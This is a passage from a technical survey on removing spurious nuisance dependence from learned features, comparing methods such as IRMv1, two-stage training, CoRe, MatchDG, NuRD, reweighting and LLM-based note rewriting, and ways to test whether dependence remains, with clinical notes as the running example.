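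IRMv1, the usual approximation to IRM, has the same weakness. Its penalty is the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a factor that multiplies the network's output. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the training losses sum to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change. A low training loss therefore makes the penalty small whichever features the network uses.

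In one experiment, the image network ResNet-18 was trained on digits whose colour correlated with the label. The IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero in the last 50 epochs. Test performance was still worse than with two modified penalties, but IRMv1 was 64.7% accurate, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training. On PACS, the dataset with four artistic styles, IRMv1 scored 75.5% and ordinary training 76.7%. A penalty near zero can therefore accompany a large improvement over ordinary training or none.

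### Training in two stages

Wald and colleagues' algorithm avoids the problem by imposing invariance only after most of the fitting is done:

1. Split each hospital's data in half. On the first half, train one classifier per hospital, w₁ and w₂. These may fit their training data perfectly.
2. On the second half, combine them into v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Choose v₁ and v₂ to predict well, subject to the average output for patients with the condition being equal at both hospitals.

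Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + θ₁μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + θ₂μ_s, so the constraint becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, then v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1 satisfy it, and v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ is 0.5μ_c, with no style component. The second stage fits only two numbers, on notes that the first stage didn't use, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by memorising them. The guarantee requires θ₁ and θ₂ to differ, because otherwise style cannot be distinguished from content.

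In a simulation with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, Wald and colleagues compared this two-stage algorithm with ordinary training, MMD, CORAL, IRMv1, group DRO and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. With few features, the invariance methods had much better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Above about 100 features, all the methods except the two-stage algorithm began to fit the training data perfectly, and their robust accuracy fell towards that of ordinary training as the number of features grew. The two-stage algorithm still learned robust classifiers, even though its second stage used the same VREx penalty that had failed when applied directly, so the benefit came from separating the stages.

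The Waterbirds experiment used features from a pretrained ResNet-18, randomly expanded to between 50 and 2,500 features, to train a linear classifier on 4,795 images. The penalty was meant to equalise the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed on land and water backgrounds. It reduced the gap between these shares when there were few features, but had no effect from about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by a relative 20% on average, whatever the number of features, so a gap of 10 percentage points would become 8. Both stages used the whole training set in this experiment, which weakens the protection against memorising.

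The method needs enough data to train a classifier for every group. It suits two hospitals but not 4,000 caregivers with five notes each.

### Invariant features that are hard to compute

Even when the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a set of variables whose best linear predictor is non-zero and the same in two environments. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. More data wouldn't help, because the result holds even when the covariances are known exactly.

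*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which exhaustive search can find a single invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. The result assumes, without proof, that a certain sparse prediction problem is hard. The hard part in these cases is finding the content signal among many uninformative features. The one style feature is easy to detect, so the result has little bearing on whether a matching penalty can remove a known shortcut.

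In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. There were only 4,845 sets of four features to check, but choosing 10 features from 512 would mean checking about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a sample-size threshold that applies to any method, however much computation it uses. In a Gaussian model with k invariant dimensions out of d and |E| environments, the number of examples needed per environment is about

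n* = C × k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here γ measures how much the relation between the style features and the label differs between environments (it is not Wald and colleagues' margin). C depends on the noise and covariances. With fewer than n*/2 examples per environment, every method has a large worst-case error. With more than 2n*, at least one method has an error that shrinks as n grows.

Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples required, which does not depend on the number of environments. Splitting a fixed dataset into more environments therefore helps only if it increases γ. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. The result also assumes that the environments differ in every style direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of style features, as in the argument about means at the start of this section. IFM needs fewer environments because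 its model also has random differences in covariance.

### Evidence from large pretrained models

Recent results for pretrained image networks give only limited support to matching penalties. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), a reproduction of CORAL scored 82.9% on PACS, against 84.1% for ordinary training. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, it scored 75.6% against 74.5%. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when the pretrained features are strong, other leading methods often do barely better than a simple linear classifier, or do worse. The examples it gives are not matching penalties, and these datasets mostly test changes of style or source rather than a shortcut whose link to the label reverses.

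Results for language models are more encouraging. Veitch and colleagues improved worst-cell accuracy by fine-tuning BERT with a label-conditional penalty. The MMD penalty that Wang and colleagues used on 8-billion-parameter reward models made a chatbot much less likely to repeat a sycophantic phrase. The dataset for this task had only 1,727 examples, so a model of that size could probably have memorised it. But the penalty applied to a single number, the reward, and the phrase occurred in both chosen and rejected responses. Wald and colleagues' theorem also wouldn't apply if training stopped before the model fitted every example.

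Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, avoid using a fixed set of training outputs. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For pairs where it should not, one of their penalties is half the squared difference between the average rewards for responses to the two prompts. The model can generate many new responses to each prompt, so these averages need not be based on a single example. Standard reinforcement learning had increased differences in response quality between demographic groups, and their methods reduced these differences while preserving overall quality.

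## What to use when groups are too small to match

If a caregiver wrote only one note, nothing in the records separates that person's style from the patient's condition, so any remedy has to bring in outside knowledge. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that any algorithm that learns only from inputs and labels fails on some problem. On that problem, some predictor is 90% accurate however the nuisance relates to the label, but the algorithm's predictor is no better than chance under at least one such relation. They prove this by constructing two problems that have the same training data but need incompatible predictors. A caregiver number that occurs only once doesn't help an algorithm tell the two problems apart.

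The methods below use different kinds of extra knowledge: which caregivers are alike, which notes describe the same patient, how well the nuisance predicts the label, or how a note would read if someone else had written it.

### Merging nuisance values

The simplest remedy is to replace the caregiver with something coarser, such as the department. If the 4,000 caregivers in the running example work in 20 departments, the 20,000 notes fall into 40 cells of 500 notes on average. The ordinary label-conditional penalty then works again, provided departments have patients with both labels. If only a few groups remain, the two-stage algorithm by Wald and colleagues also becomes an option. (For a variable such as age, kernel smoothing does the merging gradually.)

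Features that match across caregivers also match across departments, but the reverse isn't always true. Merging therefore assumes that style differences within a department don't predict the label, which can easily be false. Puli and colleagues mention that departments of the same hospital can use different X-ray scanners, which leave traces in the image that correlate with the label. Suppose two hospitals each have an emergency department with a portable scanner and an outpatient department with a fixed one. Each department supplies 1,000 images, and 80% of the emergency patients and 20% of the outpatients have pneumonia. The rule "portable scanner means pneumonia" is right for 80% of the images.

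Merging the departments within each hospital and using the hospital as Z gives this rule no penalty. The portable scanner produced 80% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of the others at each hospital, so within each label the feature has the same distribution at both. Merging the two emergency departments into one group and the two outpatient departments into another would give the rule a penalty.

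Puli and colleagues suggest merging nuisance values that predict the label equally well, which leads to the second grouping. For a binary label, this means grouping caregivers by s(z) = p(y = 1 | z), the share of their patients who have the condition. This works against any shortcut h(Z) that depends on the note only through the caregiver. Among caregivers with the same s, knowing which one wrote the note gives no further information about the label, so P(h | y, s) = P(h | s). Matching across the merged groups requires P(h | y, s) = P(h | y), so P(h | y) = P(h | s) for every label that occurs in the group. If even one group contains both labels, h has the same distribution for both and can't predict the label.

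In the running example, every caregiver at hospital A sees the condition in 90% of patients and every caregiver at B in 10%, so grouping caregivers by their true rate recovers the two hospitals. But the rate is hard to estimate from only five notes per caregiver. Most caregivers' notes all have the same label, so grouping by observed rate would leave these caregivers in single-label groups. A model that predicts the rate from specialty or department avoids this. The idea is a proposal for future work and has not been tested.

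### Several examples of the same patient

A dataset often contains several notes about one patient by different caregivers. These notes share the clinical content and differ in style, so a network that gives them different outputs is probably responding to style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, turn this into a penalty called CoRe. Put all examples with the same label and the same identity into one group. With m groups, nⱼ examples in group j, and f̄ⱼ as the average output in that group, the penalty is

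CoRe = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ in j (f(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)²

If a patient has two notes with outputs 2 and 4, that patient contributes ((2 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²)/2 = 1 to the CoRe penalty. The notes in a CoRe group share what the network should keep, and a patient with only one note contributes zero. In label-conditional matching, the examples in a group instead share the nuisance, so a group with only one example either drops out of the penalty or makes it discourage all variation.

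Singletons dilute the average, which matters when setting λ. If 20,000 notes include 500 pairs and 19,000 singletons, m is 19,500, and the pairs' contribution to the average is 39 times smaller than it would be without the singletons.

The method needs enough grouped examples, but nobody has to record or even name the nuisance. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's theorem for a linear model requires c = n − m, the number of examples minus the number of groups, to be at least q, the number of style dimensions. Subtracting one note from another about the same patient cancels the content and leaves a pure style difference, and a very strong penalty forces the classifier to ignore that direction. A group of nⱼ notes supplies nⱼ − 1 such differences. With ten style dimensions, nine differences leave at least one direction in which the classifier can still use style, and ten linearly independent ones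 leave none. For 512 style dimensions, 512 pairs are enough in principle, whether the notes come from two caregivers or 4,000.

Under these conditions, the theorem states that CoRe reaches the best possible worst-case loss as the sample size and penalty weight grow, even for arbitrarily large shifts in style, while ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss.

The experiments support the theory. In a two-dimensional simulation with 20,000 examples, of which 500 counted as grouped, the error after a change of style fell from about 51% to nearly zero. A more realistic test used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, and asked whether the person wore glasses. In training, photos with glasses had stronger JPEG compression, and in the test data photos without glasses did. With 5,000 grouped examples among 20,000, the results were:

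| Method | Error, association reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65% |
| CoRe, different photos of the same person | 28% |
| CoRe, the same photo at two compression levels | 13% |

The last row is better because only the compression differs within a pair, whereas two photos of a person also differ in pose and lighting. Adding the recompressed copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, since the copies had the same correlation with the label. The penalty also increased the error on data with the original association, from 2% with ordinary training to 13% with different photos of the same person.

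When every group is a singleton, the biased MMD penalty becomes the variance of all outputs with the same label. Another of their experiments tests this penalty on classifying photos as showing men or women when, in training, mostly the men wore glasses. With the association reversed at test time, CoRe lowered the error from 38.5% to 24.1% using 500 grouped examples among 16,982. This penalty, which doesn't use identities, gave no improvement.

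CoRe fails when the harmful variation doesn't occur within groups. If each patient has seen only one caregiver, no pair contains two caregivers' styles. The lookup table from person to diagnosis, which caused trouble in the EEG studies, also has a penalty of zero because it gives the same output for all of a person's recordings. CoRe can also fail when legitimate content changes within a group. A patient may recover between two notes, and the penalty then discourages the network from changing its output to reflect the recovery. Pairing notes from the same day reduces this risk.

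### When matching by label is too coarse

Identities can help even when every cell has enough examples. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example in which features match perfectly within each label but the classifier still fails on a new domain. In a medical version, the domains are hospitals, and patients have the condition when their true severity is above zero. Each hospital adds a constant offset when it records severity, and the offset is visible elsewhere in the note. Values are uniformly distributed over each range in the table.

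| Hospital | Offset | True severity, condition | True severity, no condition | Recorded, condition | Recorded, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Recorded severity has the same distribution at hospitals 1 and 2 within each label, and a cutoff of 1.5 classifies every training patient correctly. At the new hospital, that cutoff identifies only a quarter of the patients with the condition, and its accuracy is 62.5%. Subtracting the offset gives the true severity, which works at every hospital but violates label-conditional matching because the two training hospitals see patients of different severity.

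Mahajan and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the content has the same distribution at every hospital within each label, but even that may not be enough in practice. They built a dataset with a simple shortcut and a more complicated stable feature, whose distribution was about the same in both training sources. On test data where the shortcut no longer worked, ordinary training scored 57.6%, label-conditional MMD 58.9% and label-conditional CORAL 64.7%. Training with a penalty on the distance between examples with the same value of the stable feature scored 77.8%. They suspect that the network learns the shortcut first and keeps it because the network can shift the shortcut's distributions until they match.

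The penalty that worked is close to CoRe: it adds up the distances between the features of examples that show the same object in different environments. When nobody knows which examples show the same object, their method MatchDG tries to find out:

1. Pair each example at random with one that has the same label but comes from another environment.
2. Train a network to give paired examples similar features and examples with different labels different features.
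3. Every few epochs, pair each example again, now with its nearest neighbour of the same label in another environment.
4. When the pairs have settled, train a classifier with a penalty on the distance between paired features.

MatchDG assumes that examples with the same label have more similar content than examples with different labels. It needs only one note from a caregiver, as long as another caregiver has a note with the same label. But the pairs it chooses may be wrong. On rotated handwritten digits, where the true pairs are known, 29% of MatchDG's pairs were correct. With training images at only two angles, accuracy at new angles was 59.7% with ordinary training, 63.8% with random same-label pairs, 69.7% with MatchDG and 80.4% with the true pairs.

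MatchDG's results on chest X-rays were less convincing. Mahajan and colleagues introduced a shortcut by shifting the healthy training images downwards. MatchDG improved accuracy from 55.1% to 58.2% on one new source, but lowered it from 60.9% to 59.0% on another. Matching wrong pairs penalises real differences between patients, so known pairs are safer than guessed ones.

### Reweighting with a model of the nuisance

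Reweighting removes the correlation from the data, without constraining the network's features, by giving each example the weight p(y)/p(y | z). In the two-hospital table, the weights are 0.56 in the common cells and 5 in the rare ones, the same as for the reweighted adversary. Each cell then has a total weight of 5,000, and the hospital no longer predicts the label.

The weights become very large as overlap weakens. In the next table, each hospital still has 10,000 notes, but the rare cells get smaller. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted notes that would give an average with the same precision.

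| Notes in each rare cell | Weight of a rare note | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 7,200 |
| 100 | 50 | 792 |
| 10 | 500 | 80 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 8 |

With one note in each rare cell, two notes carry half of the total weight, and a coding error in either could ruin the classifier. If the rare cells are empty, every remaining note gets a weight of 0.5, so the correlation stays as strong as before. The overlap argument for single-label groups therefore also applies to reweighting, which can only increase the influence of counterexamples already in the data.

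For small groups, p(y | z) has to come from a model instead of counts, as in the earlier chest X-ray example. Puli and colleagues do this in the first step of their method, NuRD (nuisance-randomized distillation). A flexible model could memorise the training labels and output p(y | z) ≈ 1 for every example, which would make the weights useless. To prevent this, they use cross-fitting, which means splitting the data, training the weight model on some parts and computing weights for the rest. For caregivers, the model's inputs could be specialty, department and years of experience.

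Reweighting alone doesn't deal with features that mix content and style. Suppose a feature equals y + z plus noise. Even when y and z are independent, it helps to predict y, so the classifier will use it and then make errors when z relates to y differently. NuRD therefore has a second step, distillation, which trains the network on the reweighted data to maximise

E[log p(y | φ(x))] − λ × I((y, φ(x)); z)

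where I is mutual information. Because the weights have already made y independent of z, the second term is zero exactly when φ(X) ⟂ Z | Y. NuRD thus asks for label-conditional independence as well. The difference is in the estimation. A second network, the critic, measures the dependence using the whole nuisance as input, so it can exploit similarities between nuisance values that never repeat. If z is only a patient number, the critic has the same problem as an adversary with one class per note.

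Puli and colleagues used the border of each image as the nuisance and reversed the association between label and source in the test data. The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two databases:

| Task | Ordinary, same association | NuRD, same association | Ordinary, reversed | NuRD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% |
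| Pneumonia | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% |

A bird classifier trained on data without the association reached 90%, so NuRD recovered about two thirds of the loss. On the X-rays, NuRD's 61% is a large improvement but not far above chance. NuRD can correct only for what the chosen nuisance captures, and the border may not contain everything that distinguishes the databases. A second version, which generates new images for each combination of label and nuisance, reached 41% on the X-rays and was no better than chance on the birds. Puli and colleagues suspect the cause was poor image quality and, for the birds, too little training data.

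### When nobody recorded the nuisance

Someone who knows what the content looks like can estimate the weights without recording the nuisance. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues destroy the content, for example by shuffling the patches of an image or the words of a sentence, and train a model to predict the label from what is left. Any accuracy above chance must come from the nuisance, so the model's predictions can replace p(y | z) in the weights. On birds, sentence pairs and chest X-rays, this method did better than ordinary training when the association between nuisance and label changed.

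The corruption has to remove the content and keep the nuisance features. Shuffling the words of a clinical note would still leave "fever" and "pneumonia" in the text, so deleting medical terms would be better. If too much content survives, patients whose notes are clinically misleading get more weight.

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, need neither a recorded nuisance nor a corruption. They rely on the tendency of networks to learn shortcuts early:

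1. Train a network on a random part of the data, typically 30% to 50%, with an extra penalty that pulls together the features of examples with the same label. This network should mostly learn the shortcut.
2. Compute its features for all the data. Within each class, choose weights that bring the mean and covariance of these features as close as possible to those of the whole dataset.
3. Train a new classifier on examples drawn according to the weights.

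If the first network recognises hospital A's style, the second step gives more weight to A's patients without the condition and B's patients with it, because these look like the other class. This resembles label-conditional matching in reverse, since it reweights the data to make the shortcut features independent of the label and places no constraint on the final network. The weights are limited so that, at the usual setting, no example can count more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as another with the same label. Removing the correlation in the two-hospital table requires a ratio of 9, but with ten notes in each rare cell it would require 999, so much of the correlation would remain.

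Accuracy in the worst cell was close to that of group DRO, which uses the recorded nuisance. The third dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments, and the nuisance is whether a comment mentions demographic groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% |
| Class-conditional balancing | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% |

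These results are good for a method that uses so little information, but *Nuisances via Negativa* explains why they can't hold in general. If the content is easier to learn than the shortcut, the first network learns the content, and the weights then discourage learning it. The shortcuts in the bird and face datasets are conspicuous, but a caregiver's phrasing is a subtle one.

### Generating the missing notes

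If someone could produce the note that each caregiver would have written about each patient, the correlation between style and condition would vanish, and no penalty would be needed. Feder and colleagues try to approximate this with a method called CATO, which trains a model on the original notes and on generated versions that keep the original label. CATO generates these versions in one of two ways.

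The first works with feature vectors and needs an earlier note about the same patient. To estimate how patient i's discharge summary would look if caregiver c had written it, find another patient j with the same earlier caregiver and similar medications and laboratory results, whose discharge summary c did write. Then add j's change to i's earlier note:

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier)

If a feature went from 2 to 6 for patient j and was 3 in patient i's earlier note, the estimate is 3 + (6 − 2) = 7. Economists use the same reasoning, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effect of a policy. The method assumes that caregiver c would have changed both patients' notes in the same way.

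The second way is to prompt a language model to rewrite the note in the style of matched notes by caregiver c. Matching is essential because the model could otherwise mistake a fact about c's patients for part of c's style. For example, if c mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a model that imitates c's notes without further information may invent blood pressure readings. Both versions therefore assume that the recorded data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, account for everything that influences both who writes the note and what it contains.

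CATO partly solves the problem of singletons. It can rewrite a caregiver's only note in the style of caregivers with many notes, but it can't use that caregiver as a model for rewriting others' notes. Feder and colleagues generated versions only for caregivers who had notes on more than one patient. Single-label groups are harder because the matched notes must have the same label as the original. If the original is about a patient with the condition, a caregiver who never saw such a patient has no notes to match.

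### Sample sizes for reweighting and rewriting

Feder and colleagues compare the two approaches through upper bounds on the error in data where style and label are independent. With N notes and a probability of at least 1 − δ, reweighting adds to the training error at most

√(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d∞ log(1/δ)/N

and generated notes add at most

√(log(1/δ)/N) + average distance between generated and real notes + a term that vanishes for perfect versions

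d₂ is the number of notes divided by the effective sample size, and d∞ is the largest weight. The paper inverts the ratio inside d₂, which would keep d₂ finite even with an empty cell. For the two-hospital table, d₂ is 20,000/7,200 ≈ 2.8. It rises to 250 when each rare cell has ten notes. To make the two square roots equal, reweighting needs 2d₂ times as many notes, or about 6 times as many in the first case and 500 times in the second.

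However, the distance between generated and real notes doesn't shrink as N grows. It is a total variation distance, so it is close to 1 whenever someone can reliably tell generated notes from real ones, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The comparison shows that rewriting has an advantage under strong correlation, but it can't show whether a particular language model is good enough.

In a simulation, Feder and colleagues deliberately degraded the generated versions so that they contained only about a fifth of the required change in style. These versions still outperformed the alternatives when the correlation was strong.

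### CATO on clinical notes and restaurant reviews

The clinical test used the version with feature vectors. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III to recognise clinical conditions and tested them on notes from other hospitals. CATO improved precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training. An MMD penalty, reweighting, IRM and group DRO also helped, but substantially less. Asking a language model for more examples, without matching, gave the best results on MIMIC-III itself but smaller gains than any of these methods on the other hospitals' notes.

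The second test used 1,755 restaurant reviews. The label was the rating, and the nuisance was whether the review mentioned food. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that the two had a correlation of 0.72, and had a language model rewrite reviews to be more or less concise about food.

| Method | Accuracy when the association changes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.64 |
| More examples without matching | 0.62 |
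| Reweighting | 0.68 |
| Matched examples, one new review each | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.75 |

The experiment supports rewriting over reweighting, but its nuisance has only two values, so it provides little evidence about a nuisance with thousands of values, such as caregiver identity. The clinical test is closer to that case, and CATO's lead over MMD in that test is the best available evidence for using generated notes.

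### What rewriting adds and loses

Language models have improved since 2023, but recent studies still find errors that matter for medical labels. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrase the notes in two MIMIC databases, then trained and tested classifiers on the results. The classifiers predicted readmission and death in hospital about as well as with the original notes, but were 4% to 10% worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes.

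The loss came mostly from omissions. When Llama-3.1 rephrased long notes, about 90% of the facts in the new versions were correct, but only 31% of the original facts survived. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words preserved 79%, though correctness fell to 87% because the model had less context. Rewriting may therefore be safe for a coarse label such as mortality, but it may remove the evidence for a rare condition that the note mentions only once. Even so, Liu and colleagues predicted rare diagnosis codes better when they added rephrased notes to the real ones.

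A language model can also invent facts when it rewrites text. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) examined rewrites of patients' own accounts into clinical language. In 34% of them, the model stated an age that the patient had not given, and for one style of account, 29% contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the original. If such additions depend on the label, rewriting creates a new shortcut. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the language model a list of clinical terms to preserve, then checks that the terms that define the label are still present. This catches only omissions, so a user should also check the rewrite for facts that aren't in the original.

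Poorly written counterfactual texts can be worse than none. In *Macro* (2026), texts from simple prompts lowered ordinary accuracy on two multilingual classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while texts from a model trained to write better counterfactuals raised it on both. But for one of these datasets, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that simple prompting generally improved accuracy on counterfactuals written by people, which is closer to what a hospital wants from the method. *CoBA* (2025) notes that examples generated to correct one model's biases may not help another model.

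Some of these methods change the content and keep the nuisance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds phrases that predict the label in sentence pairs, then has a language model write new pairs with the same phrase and a different label. Several other models check the results. This fills empty cells, so it could in principle restore overlap in single-label groups. For clinical notes, the language model would have to invent a patient with a different illness and describe that patient in the caregiver's style, with no real note for comparison.

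A penalty can also use generated versions of an image as pairs. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the bird in each Waterbirds image, generated four new backgrounds and trained the network to give all versions of the same bird similar features. After further training with group DRO, accuracy in the worst cell was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% without the pairing step and the 91.6% they list for group DRO without any generated images. As with the recompressed photos in the CoRe experiment, telling the network which images show the same object helped more than adding the images. Yadav and colleagues caution that the results depend on the quality of the generated versions.

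### Choosing a method

For the running example, CoRe is probably the best starting point, since several caregivers usually write about the same patient during one hospital stay and these notes are real rather than generated. Reweighting by department is an easy baseline to compare it with. Rewriting is worth the effort when the rare cells are too small for reweighting and someone can check the generated notes.

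| Available knowledge | Method | What the data must contain | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which nuisance values are alike | Merge them, then match within labels | Well-filled cells and overlap after merging | The harmful variation lies inside a merged group |
| Which examples show the same object | CoRe | At least as many grouped examples as style dimensions | Style is constant within objects, or content changes |
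| Objects in different environments are similar, but the pairs are unknown | MatchDG | Examples of each label in at least two environments | Wrong pairs penalise real differences |
| A nuisance from which a model can predict the label | Reweighting or NuRD | Every label for every kind of nuisance value | Weights explode, or the nuisance misses part of the shortcut |
| How to destroy the content of an input | Reweighting with a model trained on corrupted inputs | Some examples that contradict the shortcut | Content survives, or the nuisance doesn't |
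| The shortcut is easier to learn than the content | Class-conditional balancing | Some examples that contradict the shortcut | The first network learns the content |
| How to rewrite an input with another nuisance value | CATO, or generated pairs with a penalty | Examples of the target style with the same label | Rewriting adds or loses facts |
| Only a unique identifier for each example | None of these | New data in which nuisance values repeat with different labels | |

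## Checking whether the dependence has been removed

Whichever method a hospital uses, a low penalty during training is weak evidence that the dependence has been removed. Training can lower the penalty in other ways, such as memorising the notes, shrinking the features or fooling one particular adversary. With single-label groups or singletons, the penalty can be zero before training starts. A useful check needs notes that were not used in training.

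### The penalty on held-out notes

The first check is to recompute the penalty on held-out patients. The result needs a reference point, because a biased estimate is above zero even when the features match perfectly, and an unbiased one fluctuates around zero. Shuffling provides one:

1. Compute the penalty T on the held-out notes.
2. Within each label, shuffle the hospital names among the notes, leave the features alone and compute the penalty again.
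3. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a penalty of at least T)/1,000.

If φ(X) ⟂ Z | Y holds and the notes are independent, every shuffle is as likely as the real assignment. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time, however few notes there are. If patients have several notes each, the user should shuffle whole patients. Shuffling across labels would test marginal independence instead, and a perfect predictor would fail that test.

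In the earlier example, the features are 1 and 2 at hospital A and 3 and 4 at hospital B, and the biased squared MMD is 4. The six ways to assign two notes to each hospital give 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the exact p-value is 2/6, even though 4 looks large. This is the smallest p-value possible with two notes per cell. With four notes per cell there are 70 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

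With many thousands of notes, even a trivial mismatch gives a tiny p-value, so it helps to compare T with the same statistic for a network trained with λ = 0, after standardising both sets of features. If the shuffles are also run on the training notes and the real penalty is lower than almost all the shuffled ones, the network has fitted the particular notes in each cell.

### A fresh probe

A probe is a new classifier trained to predict Z from the trained network's features. It has to be new because an adversary can fail to predict Z during training even when the features still contain information about it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race from the features. After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy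 was 49.0%, about the same as guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the final features of the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

Without an adversary, the fresh classifier's accuracy was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information. Using five adversaries lowered the accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not learn the main task at all. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting as the explanation, since they could also recover race, gender and age from the training tweets.

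Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, qualified this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) by retesting the probes for gender and age on new data. After adversarial training, the gender probe was 53.7% accurate on held-out tweets from the original collection and 52.6% accurate on tweets by 100 new authors. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, its accuracy was between 48% and 50%. They concluded that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample. They didn't retest race, the attribute for which Elazar and Goldberg had used unseen tweets.

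An adversary that predicts the attribute no better than chance is poor evidence that the dependence has been removed. A probe that does recover the attribute doesn't show a lasting dependence either, unless it also works on new people. Later studies still find leftover information. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a separate logistic regression recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes after adversarial training.

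For label-conditional matching, the probe also needs the label. In the two-hospital table, a probe that receives only the perfect predictor's output identifies the hospital 90% of the time, although nothing is wrong. The right baseline is a predictor of Z that knows only Y:

gain = log loss from Y alone − log loss from φ(X) and Y

If the baseline uses the true hospital frequencies for each label, the expected gain can't exceed the conditional mutual information between φ(X) and Z given Y. A clear gain on new notes therefore shows that φ(X) depends on Z given Y, but a gain of zero may only mean that the probe is too weak. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) instead trains a separate probe within each label on balanced data, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

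In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a probe can be when it isn't given the label. They removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, then matched features across demographic groups, either marginally or within each label. They then trained five probes on separate data and recorded the highest AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. The last column is the difference in error rates between groups within a label.

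| Dataset | Matching | Probe AUC, all examples | Probe AUC, within label | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | None | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| | Marginal | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| | Marginal | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | None | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
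| | Marginal | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

On the Dutch data, someone who looked only at the third column would choose marginal matching, even though it left the groups easy to tell apart within each label and made the error-rate gap six times as large. No method brought the probe scores down to 0.5, so a user should expect some dependence to remain and ask how much it matters.

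The five probes were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks. Using several kinds is sensible because a non-linear probe can readily recover an attribute after a method has removed all linear traces of it (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*).

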